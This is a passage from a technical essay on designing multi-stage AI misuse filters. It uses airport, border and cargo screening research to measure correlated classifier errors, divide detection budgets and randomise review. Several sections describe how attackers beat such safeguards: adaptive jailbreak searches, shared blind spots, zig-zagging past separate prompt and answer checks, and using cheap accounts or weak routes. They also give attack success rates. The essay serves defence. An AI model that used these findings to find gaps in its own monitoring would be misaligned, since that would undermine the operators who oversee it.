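| Second stage must confirm | 0.5 | 85.5% | 0.5% |

If either stage can block a request on its own, the designer wants stages that miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same harmless requests. If the second stage must confirm the first stage's decision to block, the designer wants stages that catch the same attacks but raise false alarms on different harmless requests. Correlated false alarms are especially damaging to a confirming cascade, raising the false-alarm rate fiftyfold in this example.

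Ports that scan each container with several sensors face a related decision about which combinations of alarms should trigger a costlier inspection. McLay and Dreiding (2012) model this decision in *Multilevel, threshold-based policies for cargo container security screening systems*, allowing the sensors to be dependent and sorting containers into risk groups. They then find the alarm rule for each group that catches the most nuclear material within a fixed inspection budget.

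Inspecting the containers that set off the most alarms can be a mistake, as Dreiding (2010) explains in *Allocating Homeland Security Screening Resources Using Knapsack Problem Models*, a thesis that McLay supervised. Some harmless cargo, such as bananas and cat litter, is naturally radioactive and tends to set off every radiation sensor.

The next table applies her illustrative inputs to five sensors. Radioactive cargo makes up 2.5% of containers and sets off each sensor 95% of the time, with or without a weapon inside. Other cargo sets off each sensor 0.1% of the time without a weapon inside and 50% of the time with one. Smugglers hide weapons in each kind of cargo equally often.

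| Alarms | Containers with a weapon | Harmless containers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 97% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 7.8% | 0.49% | 16 |
| 2 | 15.7% | 0.004% | 4,100 |
| 3 | 16.7% | 0.05% | 310 |
| 4 | 18.0% | 0.51% | 35 |
| 5 | 40.3% | 1.93% | 21 |

A container that sets off two sensors is far more suspicious than one that sets off five. Harmless cargo nearly always sets off four or five sensors if it is radioactive and none if it isn't, so it rarely sets off two. As in the Neyman–Pearson test, results are ranked by likelihood ratio, highest first.

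A port that can afford to inspect 2% of containers would inspect every container with two, three or four alarms and about three quarters of those with five, catching 80% of weapons. A rule that never favours a container with fewer alarms over one with more catches at most 72%, by inspecting a random 80% of containers with two or more alarms. McLay and Dreiding found no significant loss from requiring a threshold in their example, so the loss depends on the inputs.

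Dreiding's full model also sorts containers by expected radiation and catches 81% with five sensors, compared with 63% with one. The sensors in her model err independently once the container's contents are fixed; if their errors were perfectly dependent, five sensors would do no better than one.

AI classifiers can have the same problem as radiation sensors. If five classifiers all react to virology vocabulary, five flags may only mean that the user is a virologist. Designers should therefore measure how suspicious each combination of flags is rather than count the flags.

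### Correlation that an attacker creates

The correlations so far are averages over a fixed mix of attacks, but an attacker can search for inputs that every stage misses. If 1% of random attempts get past both stages, the search takes 100 attempts on average. If correlation raises the joint miss rate to 5.5%, the average falls to about 18. Low correlation on ordinary attacks makes the search longer, but it doesn't limit the damage once the attacker has a working input to reuse.

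Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three measurements that are easy to confuse:

- whether an attacker can get the same harmful task past each stage, using a different prompt for each;
- whether two stages miss the same prompt;
- how often an attacker gets past the assembled filter.

The researchers took all three measurements on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. Automated attacks attempted 100 harmful tasks and adapted to each safeguard. The researchers ran the main attack three times.

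When the safeguards were attacked separately, the successes were strongly correlated. Correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the strongest safeguard, an 8-billion-parameter classifier. Differences in task difficulty accounted for 71% of the average correlation. Even with no safeguard, two runs of the same attack had a correlation of 0.62, because some tasks were easier to get the model to do. No pair of safeguards was clearly above that level, so these correlations are not clear evidence of shared blind spots.

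The second measurement can also mislead. Two of the safeguards were perfectly correlated on 800 shared prompts because neither blocked any of them. Without a comparison against the unprotected model, stages that block nothing look like stages that share a blind spot.

For the third measurement, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six weaker safeguards as one filter, and the attack success rate was 57%. Multiplying the safeguards' separate attack success rates predicts only 14%, partly because this counts the model's own refusals six times. A more careful prediction is the share of tasks on which the attack had beaten every safeguard separately, which was 47%. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the same comparison gave 1.3% predicted and 6.3% measured.

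The combined safeguards also refused more harmless prompts than the separate tests suggested. In the separate tests, at least one of the seven safeguards led to a refusal on 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but the combined filter refused 83%. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

The results also depended on the attack. The 8-billion-parameter classifier cut the success rate of the first automated attack from 74% to 3%. A second kind of attack, which used about a thirtieth of the search effort, succeeded 19% of the time against that classifier and 22% against the unprotected model. A stage that stops nearly all of one attacker's attempts may therefore add very little protection against another attacker. These were small, older models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial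 filters, but the same measurement errors could occur with any filter.

### Passing the tests one at a time

An attacker may also benefit if the stages check different things in turn, such as the prompt and then the answer. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem for people who face a series of tests and can change how they present themselves between tests. For example, a job applicant who has passed the first interview can prepare only for the next.

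We can picture each applicant as a point on a map and each test as a straight line, with everyone on one side passing. To pass two tests at once, an applicant has to reach the area where the two passing sides overlap. If the tests come one after another, the applicant can cross the first line and then take the shortest route over the second, even if that means crossing back over the first. Cohen and colleagues call this a zig-zag.

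In their example, the applicant starts at (0, 0), and effort is the distance moved. The first test requires 4y − 3x ≥ 1, and the second requires x ≥ 1. The nearest point that passes both is (1, 1), at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. An applicant who takes the tests in turn can move to (0, 0.25) to pass the first, then to (1, 0.25) to pass the second. The total effort is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, although the final point fails the first test.

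This saves only 12%, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the saving has no fixed limit. Suppose an attacker starts at the origin and the tests require x/300 + y ≥ 1 and x/300 − y ≥ 1. To pass both at once, the attacker must move at least 300 units to the right. If the tests are applied in turn, the attacker can pass them by moving to (0, 1) and then to (0, −1), three units in total.

The saving is large because passing the two tests requires moving in nearly opposite directions, so the area that passes both is a narrow, distant wedge. With two straight-line tests on a map, zig-zagging saves nothing if the wedge is at least 90 degrees wide. It also saves nothing if the applicant starts out failing every test and increasing any feature can never turn a pass into a fail.

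The proposed defence raises every passing mark by the full distance an applicant can move. Any unqualified applicant fails at least one of the original tests, so they can't reach the raised mark on that test. If the tests are linear and none is redundant, no other set of linear tests accepts more qualified applicants while keeping out all the unqualified ones.

For an AI filter, this amounts to lowering every threshold, which causes more false alarms. The proof also assumes that the original tests make no mistakes when nobody manipulates them, and that the designer knows how far an attacker can move. Neither is true of an AI filter, so the defence is more useful for showing where a safety margin is needed than for calculating its size.

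A designer can also prevent the zig-zag by making the stages judge the same thing. If every stage must accept the same prompt and answer, an attacker who changes the text to pass the second stage must still pass the first. Anthropic moved in this direction when it replaced separate prompt and answer classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 test queries against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 against the replacement. The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small, and the replacement also used a larger model to check answers.

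*STACK* reports that attack success against one pipeline rose from 0% to 71% under a test that treated its stages separately.

### Do probes and classifiers miss different attacks?

*Constitutional Classifiers++* also provides the best published evidence that two stages of a commercial filter complement each other. Anthropic compared a probe with the two external classifiers from its two-stage cascade. It tested all three on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work it had not used to train the classifiers. The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's scores did. Anthropic had trained all three on similar data, so the difference probably comes from what the probe reads.

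Together, the probe and the larger classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone, at the same refusal rate on ordinary chats. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly. When the larger classifier checked only the exchanges selected by the probe, the pair could outperform that classifier alone with about a hundredth of the compute.

These were stored attacks, and Anthropic chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which somewhat inflates the measured gains. In live testing, attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the system with the probe, compared with five in 569,000 against the cascade of two external classifiers. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 such vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is weak evidence of an improvement.

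One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes blocked 89 of 100 undisguised harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an attack that had adapted to it. This was a much simpler probe on a much weaker model, but the result shows that a probe can add a different signal on old attacks and still fail against someone who searches for attacks it misses.

External classifiers may make the same mistakes because companies often build them from related models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Errors were also more correlated between more accurate models, so replacing two weak classifiers with two strong ones may make each one miss fewer attacks, but the attacks they still miss may overlap more.

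Retraining the same model is a poor way to get a stage that misses different attacks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models that judge answers. Judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If two stages each miss 10% of attacks, both would miss about 4.4% of attacks at the same-model correlation and about 3.2% at the different-model average. The study also found that using models from different families did not consistently make errors more diverse, so a designer has to measure the overlap even when the stages come from different developers.

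### Measuring dependence and choosing stages

A designer can combine these methods in the following procedure.

1. Send the same harmful and harmless exchanges to every stage, and record every score even after one stage has flagged the exchange. Logs from a working cascade are not enough, because the later stages never see what the first one cleared.

2. Run the harmful requests on the model without the filter as well, and count only the attacks that would have succeeded. In the Llama-2 test, one probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but gave almost no protection, because nearly all of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

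3. Count the attacks that all the stages miss, and compare this number with the product of the miss rates. Do this separately for each topic, language and level of difficulty, since an average can hide a group of attacks that nothing catches. Use thousands of attacks if possible. With a joint miss rate of 1%, a test of 100 attacks would find only one joint miss on average. Repeat any automated search at least three times, because Alotaibi and Ahmed's third run overturned a result that had looked clear after two.

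4. Compare candidate stages by how many of the current filter's misses they catch, with thresholds set so that the whole filter refuses the same share of harmless requests. Suppose the current filter misses 10% of attacks. Candidate A detects 95% of all attacks but only 60% of those misses, while candidate B detects 80% of both. Adding A as a stage that can block alone leaves a miss rate of 4%, and adding B leaves 2%. B is the better addition, although A is the better classifier.

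5. When looking for candidates, start with stages that read different evidence, such as activations, the full exchange or the account's history. Then try different base models and training data.

6. Have attackers search for ways past the assembled filter, using at least two unrelated kinds of attack. Add what they find to the test collection and repeat the comparison, including for stages that looked redundant the first time. Repeat it again whenever the company changes a stage or the protected model.

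## Divide the detection budget across stages and routes

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can usually ask for it by several routes. They can write in English or a less common language, use the chatbot or the programming interface, and log in from a new account or an old one. A filter rarely works equally well on all of these routes. An attacker who can compare them will pick the most rewarding one, and money spent on the others does nothing to stop that attacker.

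### Equalise the attacker's expected gain

Suppose success on route i is worth Gᵢ to the attacker, and the filter misses a share mᵢ of attacks there once the company has spent xᵢ on it. If we leave out penalties and the cost of trying, the attacker expects to gain

Gᵢ × mᵢ(xᵢ)

and chooses the route where this is highest. The company wants to push that highest value, V, as low as its budget allows.

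If one route offers the attacker a higher expected gain than the others, the company can move a little money to it from another route. This reduces the attacker's best expected gain, as long as the transfer is small enough that the other route doesn't become just as attractive. The company can keep moving money until every route it spends money on offers the same expected gain, V. It spends nothing on routes that would offer less than V even if undefended.

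In an invented example, the first route is worth 10 and the second is worth 5. The miss rate on each is e^(−x), so every unit of spending removes about 63% of the remaining misses. The budget is 4. The two routes are equally attractive when

10e^(−x₁) = 5e^(−x₂),

which means the first route needs ln 2, or about 0.69, more than the second.

| How the company divides the budget | First route gets | Second route gets | Expected gain, first route | Expected gain, second route |
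|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal expected gains | 2.35 | 1.65 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Even split | 2 | 2 | 1.35 | 0.68 |
| Best against past attacks | 3.45 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 2.87 |

In the last row, 90% of past attacks used the first route, and the company minimised the average gain over that mix. Attackers who keep to the old mix gain 0.57 on average, compared with 0.96 under the equalising rule. But attackers who notice the change move to the second route, where their expected gain is 2.87, three times what it would be under the equalising rule. Splitting the money 90 to 10, in proportion to past attacks, is worse still, at 3.35.

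If each attempt costs the attacker 1, the equalising rule deters them, because they can expect to gain only 0.96. The even split doesn't.

The company can also use the rule to calculate how much more detection budget a new product needs. If it opens a third route worth 10 and spreads the same budget over all three, the attacker's expected gain rises from 0.96 to 2.09. Keeping the gain at 0.96 would take another 2.35 units of budget.

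Detection can only improve so far on some routes. If the miss rate on the second route can't fall below 40%, the attacker can always expect a payoff of 2 there. The company needs only about 2.5 of its 4 units to hold both routes at 2, and spending more on detection for either route achieves nothing. It would do better to make the second route worth less to the attacker, for instance by offering only a weaker model there.

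A first stage that checks all traffic, such as a probe, protects every route at once. With two defended routes, spending a unit of budget on this stage is better than splitting it equally between specialised classifiers if it reduces misses on each route by more than half a unit of dedicated spending would. With ten routes, it only has to do better than a tenth of a unit on each. Having many routes therefore favours spending on the first stage, provided that it has no blind spot on any of them.

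Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games*, write the general problem as a linear programme that maximises the defender's payoff on the worst target. They assume that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. This is doubtful for AI filters, because someone who breaks filters for prestige may value every topic equally, although the harm to others differs enormously between topics. The company then has to estimate which kinds of attacker it faces and weight each by the harm they would do.

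### When attackers pick the worst fingerprints

The US border programme US-VISIT compared two fingerprints from each visitor with a watchlist of criminals and suspected terrorists. Blurred or worn prints are hard to match, so they were a weak route through the check. NIST, the US standards agency, found that at a false-match rate of 1%, the matching system recognised 99% of people with the best prints but only 53% of those with the worst. If nine in ten people on a watchlist had the best prints and the rest had the worst, the average would be 94%, which would hide the weak route.

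Wein and Baveja (2005), in *Using Fingerprint Image Quality to Improve the Identification Performance*, modelled the problem as a Stackelberg game. The government first chooses its matching rules, within a limit on average processing time per legal visitor. The terrorist then chooses the image quality that minimizes the chance of detection.

| Strategy at the border | Predicted detection rate |
|---|---|
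| Two fingers, same rule for everyone (the system in use) | 52.6% |
| Two fingers, rule depends on image quality | 73.3% |
| More than two fingers for poor prints | 94.9% |

The first improvement needed only a minor software change, according to CISAC's *Disrupting Terrorist Travel*, testimony to Congress based on this work. Hiring more inspectors would have raised detection only slightly under either two-finger strategy.

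A separate rule for poor prints places little burden on honest visitors overall because few of them have such prints. Wein told American City & County, in *Fingerprinting Under Fire*, that about 5% of the public and 10% of people on the watchlist have poor prints. A border agency that wants to keep its overall false-alarm rate at 1% could accept false alarms for 10% of visitors with poor prints if it cut the rate for everyone else to about 0.5%.

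These detection rates are model predictions that assume terrorists will exploit the weakness. CISAC openly stated its assumption that sophisticated groups would eventually send people with poor-quality fingerprints. The Department of Homeland Security later announced a switch to scanning ten fingers, according to Stanford FSI's *Biometric Analysis of the US-VISIT Program*.

Baveja and Wein (2009), in *An Effective Two-Finger, Two-Stage Biometric Strategy for the US-VISIT Program*, looked for a fix that needed no new scanners. With rules that depended on image quality, the first stage alone detected 77.1%. Face recognition as a second stage raised this to 84.1%, and a slower fingerprint matcher that compared skin texture raised it to at least 91.3%. A single stage with ten fingers would have detected 93.7%. The texture matcher's figure is less certain because Baveja and Wein had test data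 only for the poorest prints and assumed the same performance on the rest.

For an AI filter, the equivalent of a poor fingerprint might be a language or file format in which the classifier is bad at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. The easiest remedy is to set a separate threshold for that route. If that isn't enough, the company can add a later stage to the route that uses different evidence. Adding human reviewers will help little if the classifier never sends them the attacks.

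### Better screening for everyone, or a better profile

Airports also have to decide whether to improve the screening that everyone gets or the profile that selects people for more. Martonosi and Barnett, whose example showed that probing can discourage an attacker, used the same model to compare these investments. Let p₁ be the detection rate of primary screening, C the probability that the profile selects a terrorist for secondary screening, and ε the extra detection that secondary screening provides. If the airport selects very few other passengers at random, security stops an attempted attack with probability

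Q ≈ p₁ + Cε.

Raising p₁ by one percentage point raises Q by one point. A one-point rise in C adds ε points, and a one-point rise in ε adds C points. Since C and ε are both below 1, a one-point improvement in primary screening raises Q the most.

Martonosi and Barnett illustrated this with guesses of p₁ = 20%, C = 50% and ε = 30%, which give Q = 35%. Raising Q by five points would take five more points of primary screening, ten of extra detection in secondary screening, or about 17 of profile accuracy. Their guess for C lies between an earlier analysis's estimate of 90% to 96% and the 32% that CAPPS achieved on September 11, 2001, when it flagged six of the 19 hijackers.

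Deterrence can increase the benefit of better detection. The analysis assumes that a group's deterrence threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 25% and 75%. If the probability of detection, Q, is 35%, an attack would succeed 65% of the time, which is too low for 20% of groups. The overall probability of a successful attack is therefore 0.8 × 65% = 52%. Raising Q to 40% deters 30% of groups and lowers the overall probability to 0.7 × 60% = 42%, a drop of ten percentage points for a five-point increase in detection.

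The ranking compares equal improvements, but their costs may differ greatly. With these guesses, improving the profile is the better investment if a point of C costs less than 30% as much as a point of p₁. The ranking also assumes that better primary screening raises detection in secondary screening by the same amount. If detection among selected passengers stayed at 50%, an extra point of p₁ would help only against the half of terrorists whom the profile misses, so it would be worth half a point, the same as an extra point of ε. Martonosi and Barnett declined to base policy recommendations on the results because nobody knew the true values.

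In an AI filter, the closest equivalent to primary screening is any safeguard that can stop a request alone, such as the model's training to refuse. In the earlier case, the model refuses 90% of harmful requests, the first stage escalates 95% of the rest, and the second confirms 90% of those. If the safeguards err independently, one more percentage point of refusal prevents 0.145 successes per 100 attacks, compared with 0.09 for a point at the first stage and 0.095 for a point at the second. Refusal training therefore gains the most per point, but going from 90% to 91% means fixing a tenth of the model's remaining failures, which may be expensive.

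In a confirming cascade, the first stage only escalates, so p₁ is zero and Q = Cε. A one-point improvement therefore helps most at the stage with the lower detection rate.

### What to do with a suspicious profile

A profile can also make a system worse if the airport uses it badly. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security*, Cavusoglu, Koh and Raghunathan (2010) studied the US arrangement under CAPPS, in which staff searched everyone the profile flagged and sent everyone else through a screening device. They compared it with using no profile on cost, detection of attackers, reliability of the device's alarms, and inconvenience to normal passengers. Profiling was better on all four measures only if the profile was good enough relative to the device, and it could be worse on all four if the device was sufficiently good.

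They then considered sending both groups through devices with different settings. This made alarms more reliable, reduced inconvenience and improved overall welfare even when the devices were good.

An invented example shows why. A device detects 95% of attackers and falsely flags 2% of normal passengers. Its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of the same width. A profile flags 40% of attackers and 5% of normal passengers. Staff searches never miss anything, and the aim is to catch 97% of attackers.

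| Arrangement | Normal passengers searched | Attackers caught | Caught if attackers avoid the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile, lower device threshold | 3.5% | 97% | 97% |
| Staff search everyone the profile flags | 6.9% | 97% | 95% |
| Profile sets the device threshold | 2.7% | 97% | 95.6% |

Searching everyone the profile flags puts twice the burden on normal passengers that making the device more sensitive does. The profile is a weak test and the device a strong one, yet flagged passengers are searched whatever the device shows. Using the profile to set the device's threshold keeps the information from both.

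The last column shows what happens if attackers learn to look normal. Cavusoglu, Kwark and colleagues (2013) studied such gaming in *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* and found that the best profiling arrangement still did at least as well as no profile on cost, detection and searches of normal passengers. The advantage of profiling grew as the profile became harder to game. Neither of the two ways of using the profile was always better.

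This sounds more favourable than the 2010 result, but it applies to an airport that has optimised its screening with gaming in mind. In the invented example, an airport that expected every attacker to avoid the profile would give both groups the same threshold, as in the first row. The losses in the last column occur because the airport sets its thresholds as if nobody could game the profile.

Account checks play the same role in an AI filter as passenger profiles did in CAPPS, and attackers can game them by buying or ageing accounts. A new account or an unusual payment method is therefore a reason to lower the classifier's threshold for that user. Sending all such users to human review, or refusing them outright, would repeat the CAPPS arrangement, in which the profile determined who received extra screening.

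### Screening with limited capacity

A review team can read only so many exchanges an hour, so the company also has to plan around fixed capacities. Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, developed threat screening games for this problem while working with the US Transportation Security Administration. Their model has the following parts.

- **Categories.** Each passenger belongs to a category c, defined by risk level and flight, with N(c) passengers in each.
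- **Resources.** Each resource r, such as an X-ray machine or a metal detector, can handle at most L(r) passengers in a time window.
- **Teams.** A team t is a combination of resources that screens a passenger. It detects attack method m with probability E(t, m).
- **Attackers.** An attacker chooses a flight, a time window and a method, but cannot choose the risk level that the authorities have assigned.

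The screener decides n(c, t), the number of passengers in category c that team t will screen. The plan must assign every passenger to a team, so the numbers for each category add up to N(c). It must also respect capacity, so the teams that use resource r cannot screen more than L(r) passengers in total. The probability of detecting method m in category c is

the sum over all teams of E(t, m) × n(c, t) / N(c).

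A linear programme then finds the plan with the best average payoff for the screener, assuming each type of attacker makes the choice that is worst for the screener. The average weights each type by its probability.

Designers can use the same calculation to assign human reviewers. In an invented example, an hour's traffic contains 600 exchanges on topic A, worth 10 to an attacker, and 400 on topic B, worth 5. A classifier alone detects 60% of attacks, and a classifier with a reviewer detects 90%. Reviewers can read 600 exchanges an hour.

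Reviewing 60% of each topic would give an attacker an expected gain of 2.2 on topic A. The best plan reviews 485.7 exchanges on topic A and 114.3 on topic B, which limits the attacker's expected gain to 1.57 on either topic. If harmless traffic on topic A doubled, the same reviewers could cover only half of that topic's exchanges, even if they ignored topic B. The attacker's expected gain would then rise to 2.5, although no stage had become less accurate. Companies therefore need to update the plan when traffic grows.

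The company can't review 0.7 of an exchange, but it can reach these averages with a lottery. It reviews 486 and 114 exchanges in five hours out of seven, chosen at random, and 485 and 115 in the other two. When several teams share several resources, a suitable lottery may not exist. Brown and colleagues proved that finding the best plan is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their algorithm starts from the fractional solution and splits the capacity of shared resources between teams until a lottery becomes possible. It guarantees the best plan only if the split doesn't exclude the original solution.

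They tested the algorithm on randomly generated games with five risk levels, five kinds of resource, ten teams and three attack methods, averaging each result over 30 games. It matched the theoretical upper limit on the screener's payoff and ran orders of magnitude faster than the previous leading method. Plans that separated people by both risk and flight did better than plans that used only risk or treated everyone alike, as expected, because a plan with more categories can always reproduce one with fewer.

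The tests are therefore better evidence about the algorithm than about airport security. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) report in *AI for Social Impact* that later work tested these games with real airport data and proposed them for cybersecurity. According to Sinha and colleagues, the 2016 method was also too limited for Atlanta, because it could handle 110 flights an hour and 220 can leave that airport. Their faster approximation handled 280 and lost less than 1.5% of the payoff.

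The assumption about risk levels is weaker for AI filters than for airports. A traveller can't easily acquire someone else's flight history, but an attacker may be able to buy an account with years of harmless use. If so, trusted accounts are another route, and the company has to include them when it equalises expected gains.

### Honest users who leave

Brown and colleagues take the number of passengers as given. Honest users of an AI service can leave if screening is slow or often wrong, and the company then loses the benefit of serving them. *Two-stage security screening strategies in the face of strategic applicants* (Song and Zhuang, 2015) includes this loss. An approver, such as a visa office, announces how often it will screen applicants at the first stage, and how often it will rescreen those labelled "Good" and those labelled "Bad". Honest applicants and attackers then decide whether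 to apply.

An attacker applies if the chance of getting caught is below the break-even point from the basic inspection game. An honest applicant weighs the reward of getting through against the risk of a wrongful rejection and the cost of waiting. The model uses a standard formula for the average time at a stage,

W = 1 / (μ − λ),

where μ is the number of people the stage can process per unit of time and λ is the number who arrive. If a stage can process 50 people an hour, the average is six minutes when 40 arrive and a full hour when 49 do. A stage that is nearly full can therefore drive away honest users even if it makes no mistakes.

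In Song and Zhuang's illustrative baseline, deterring attackers means losing at least a fifth of the honest applicants. An attacker gives up when the chance of getting caught reaches 50%. Only the second stage can reject anyone, and it misses 5% of attackers, so the first stage has to screen at least 53% of applicants. The first stage can process 50 people per unit of time. At a 53% screening rate, no more than 95 of the 120 honest people who would like to apply can do so before the queue grows without limit.

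As the approver screens more people, honest applications first fall because the queue grows, then rise when attackers give up and stop taking up capacity, and then fall again as screening increases further. Under the best policy, the approver never screens more than it takes to deter attackers, because any further screening only reduces honest applications. Real attackers have different thresholds, so an AI company will not find one point at which they all give up.

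When the second stage had plenty of capacity, the best plan gave at least 80% of it to applicants labelled "Good". The paper's abstract states the opposite, but its results and conclusion both give this figure. This is probably because most applicants are honest and correctly labelled, so a slow line for them would drive away the most people. An AI company that adds reviewers only for its most suspicious cases could similarly leave a long queue of ordinary users waiting for appeals or wider access.

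Slides from ALERT, a security research centre, report a survey in which people's patience followed an exponential distribution, so their chance of giving up in the next moment did not depend on how long they had already waited. If 10% of users left in the first second, 10% of the remainder would leave in the next, and 65% would be gone after ten seconds. People may not behave as they say they would in a survey, but a company can measure directly how long its own users wait.

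These losses also limit the number of stages. Song and Zhuang compared one stage with two and found that the second was most worthwhile when admitting an attacker would do a moderate amount of damage. It also helped more when the first stage was fast and when honest applicants lost little by waiting. *N-stage Security Screening Strategies in the Face of Strategic Applicants* (Song and Zhuang, 2017) extends the model to any number of stages, gives a three-stage numerical example, and examines how the approver's payoff changes as stages are added.

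The best number of stages depends partly on how much harm the attacks would do. Suppose each stage catches 80% of the attacks that reach it and drives away 2% of honest users, whose use of the service is worth 1,000 units in total. If attacks would otherwise do 1,000 units of harm, the first stage prevents 800, the second 160, the third 32 and the fourth about 6. Each stage also loses 19 or 20 units of honest use, so three stages are best. If the attacks would do only 100 units of harm, the second stage prevents 16, and a single stage is best. Later stages prevent less harm when they tend to miss the same attacks as earlier ones. Baveja and Wein found that adding face recognition as a third stage, after both fingerprint matchers, did not improve performance.

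Separate lanes can reduce the burden on users the company has good reason to trust. *Modeling Precheck Parallel Screening Process in the Face of Strategic Applicants* (2018) analyses a faster lane where the approver sets how strict the entry requirement is. An AI company could similarly verify a biology laboratory once and then interrupt its researchers less often. A lenient entry requirement serves more honest users but makes the lane more attractive to attackers.

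### Where to spend the next dollar

To choose between stages, a designer can start with the route where the attacker's expected gain is highest and estimate what the same sum would achieve at each stage of that route. In this invented example, the first stage escalates 80% of attacks on the route, and the second blocks 90% of those. Reviewers read a random 10% of the exchanges that the second stage clears and catch 80% of the attacks among them. Together, these stop 72.6% of attacks. The table assumes each option costs the same.

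| Where the money goes | What it buys | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Escalates 85% of attacks instead of 80% | 77.2% |
| Second stage | Blocks 95% of the attacks it sees instead of 90% | 76.3% |
| Human review | Reviewers read 20% of cleared exchanges instead of 10% | 73.3% |
| Account checks | The first stage escalates 95% of attacks from the 30% of attackers' accounts that look suspicious | 76.7% |

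The first stage is the best investment here because later stages cannot catch what it misses. Account checks are nearly as good, but an attacker who finds an account that doesn't look suspicious brings the detection rate back down to 72.6%. If accounts are cheap, the designer should use that lower figure. The second stage would become the better investment if improving the first meant escalating so much harmless traffic that honest users began to leave.

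Doubling human review adds less than one point, because reviewers see only exchanges that the first stage escalated and even then read only a fifth of those that the second stage clears. Their time may be more useful for account bans, appeals and labelling new attacks for training, which this calculation doesn't count.

After each improvement, the designer has to compare the routes again. Suppose success on this route is worth 10 to an attacker, whose expected gain is 2.74 before the improvement and 2.28 after it. If another route offers an expected gain of 2.5, the attacker will switch to it, and the company gains only 0.24 (2.74 − 2.5). The next dollar should then go to that other route.

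## Choose what to randomise

An attacker who works out how a company has divided its detection budget can look for the exchanges that receive the least scrutiny. The company can make this harder by randomising which cleared exchanges get deeper review, what threshold a classifier uses, or which classifier checks a request.

| What the company randomises | What the attacker can't predict | Main cost |
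|---|---|---|
| Deep review of cleared exchanges | Which exchanges will get a second look | Time and computing spent on traffic that is nearly all harmless |
| A classifier's threshold | How suspicious a request can look before the classifier flags it | Extra false alarms whenever the threshold is low |
| The choice of classifier | Which classifier's blind spots will matter | Building and testing several classifiers, and sometimes relying on the weaker one |

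### Random review of cleared traffic

Suppose a company sends a random 5% of cleared exchanges to a deep review that recognises 90% of harmful ones. The review catches each harmful exchange with probability 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%, so a campaign of n harmful exchanges goes undetected with probability 0.955^n.

| Harmful exchanges in the campaign | Chance that the whole campaign stays unseen |
|---|---|
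| 1 | 95.5% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% |

Random review, like other reviews after the fact, works much better against long projects than against someone who needs a single dangerous answer. Even in a long project, the first catch comes at about the 22nd harmful exchange on average (1/0.045).

The 10% figure holds if each review errs independently. If the deep review recognised every exchange in 90% of campaigns and none in the other 10%, a campaign of 50 exchanges would have a 17% chance of going undetected. An attacker who spreads 50 exchanges over 50 accounts still has a 90% chance of losing at least one account, but may lose only that one unless the company links the accounts.

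On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, a random 5% sample is about 500,000 exchanges. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 5,200 people, so an AI model has to do nearly all of the reading. But Anthropic's probe-first cascade already escalates about 5.5% of traffic to its larger classifier, so adding a random 5% of the rest would nearly double that classifier's compute. Anyone who reads the sample will mostly see harmless users' private conversations.

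Random selection also leaves gaps. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (Kantor and Roberts, 2025) describes a US federal agency's recommendation to recheck a random tenth of employees every year. Over ten years this would miss about 35% of employees (0.9^10), although the agency inferred that it would cover everyone. A fixed rota would cover everyone, but an employee who had just passed a check would know the next one was years away. A company that reviews accounts could do half its reviews on a rota and half on random draws from all accounts.

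Random review can also show how much the filter misses. Busy US border stations can estimate this by re-inspecting a random sample of what they cleared. Kantor and Roberts doubt this would work at a stadium. If screening catches 70% of 30 prohibited items at an event, a thorough search of 10% of the people it cleared would find about one item, which is too few for a useful estimate.

### What Los Angeles airport measured

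In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program that uses a Stackelberg game to randomise the schedule of vehicle checkpoints. They later used it for dog patrols. A senior airport police official told Route Fifty, in *LAX goes reliably random*, that terrorists may watch a target for 18 to 36 months, looking for patterns.

In the first months, police at the checkpoints and on patrol recovered three firearms, stopped three cars carrying drugs and detained people of interest in another car. Route Fifty gives no comparable figures for the old schedules, so these results don't show that randomising helped. There were no terrorist incidents in that time, but attacks on any one airport are so rare that a few months without one were likely anyway.

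*Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016), a survey by a researcher who worked on security games, identifies only one deployed game that researchers had truly evaluated in the field, and explains that controlled experiments against real terrorists were not feasible. That game, TRUSTS, schedules fare inspections and other patrols on the Los Angeles Metro. In the fare-evasion experiment, its schedules did significantly better than those of a random scheduler that officers supplemented with real-time knowledge. Both sets of schedules involved chance, so the experiment supports choosing the probabilities carefully, but it did not test whether random inspections work better than a fixed timetable.

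### How often to review risky accounts

A company with risk scores for its accounts will want to review some more often than others. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) showed that, in a simple model, reviewing accounts in proportion to their risk is no better than ignoring risk.

In the model, one person in a population of N is an offender, and person j is the offender with probability p(j). Each check picks person j with probability q(j) and always recognises the offender. The screeners keep no record of whom they have already checked, as at a checkpoint that many people pass through. If j is the offender, finding them takes 1/q(j) checks on average. The overall average is therefore

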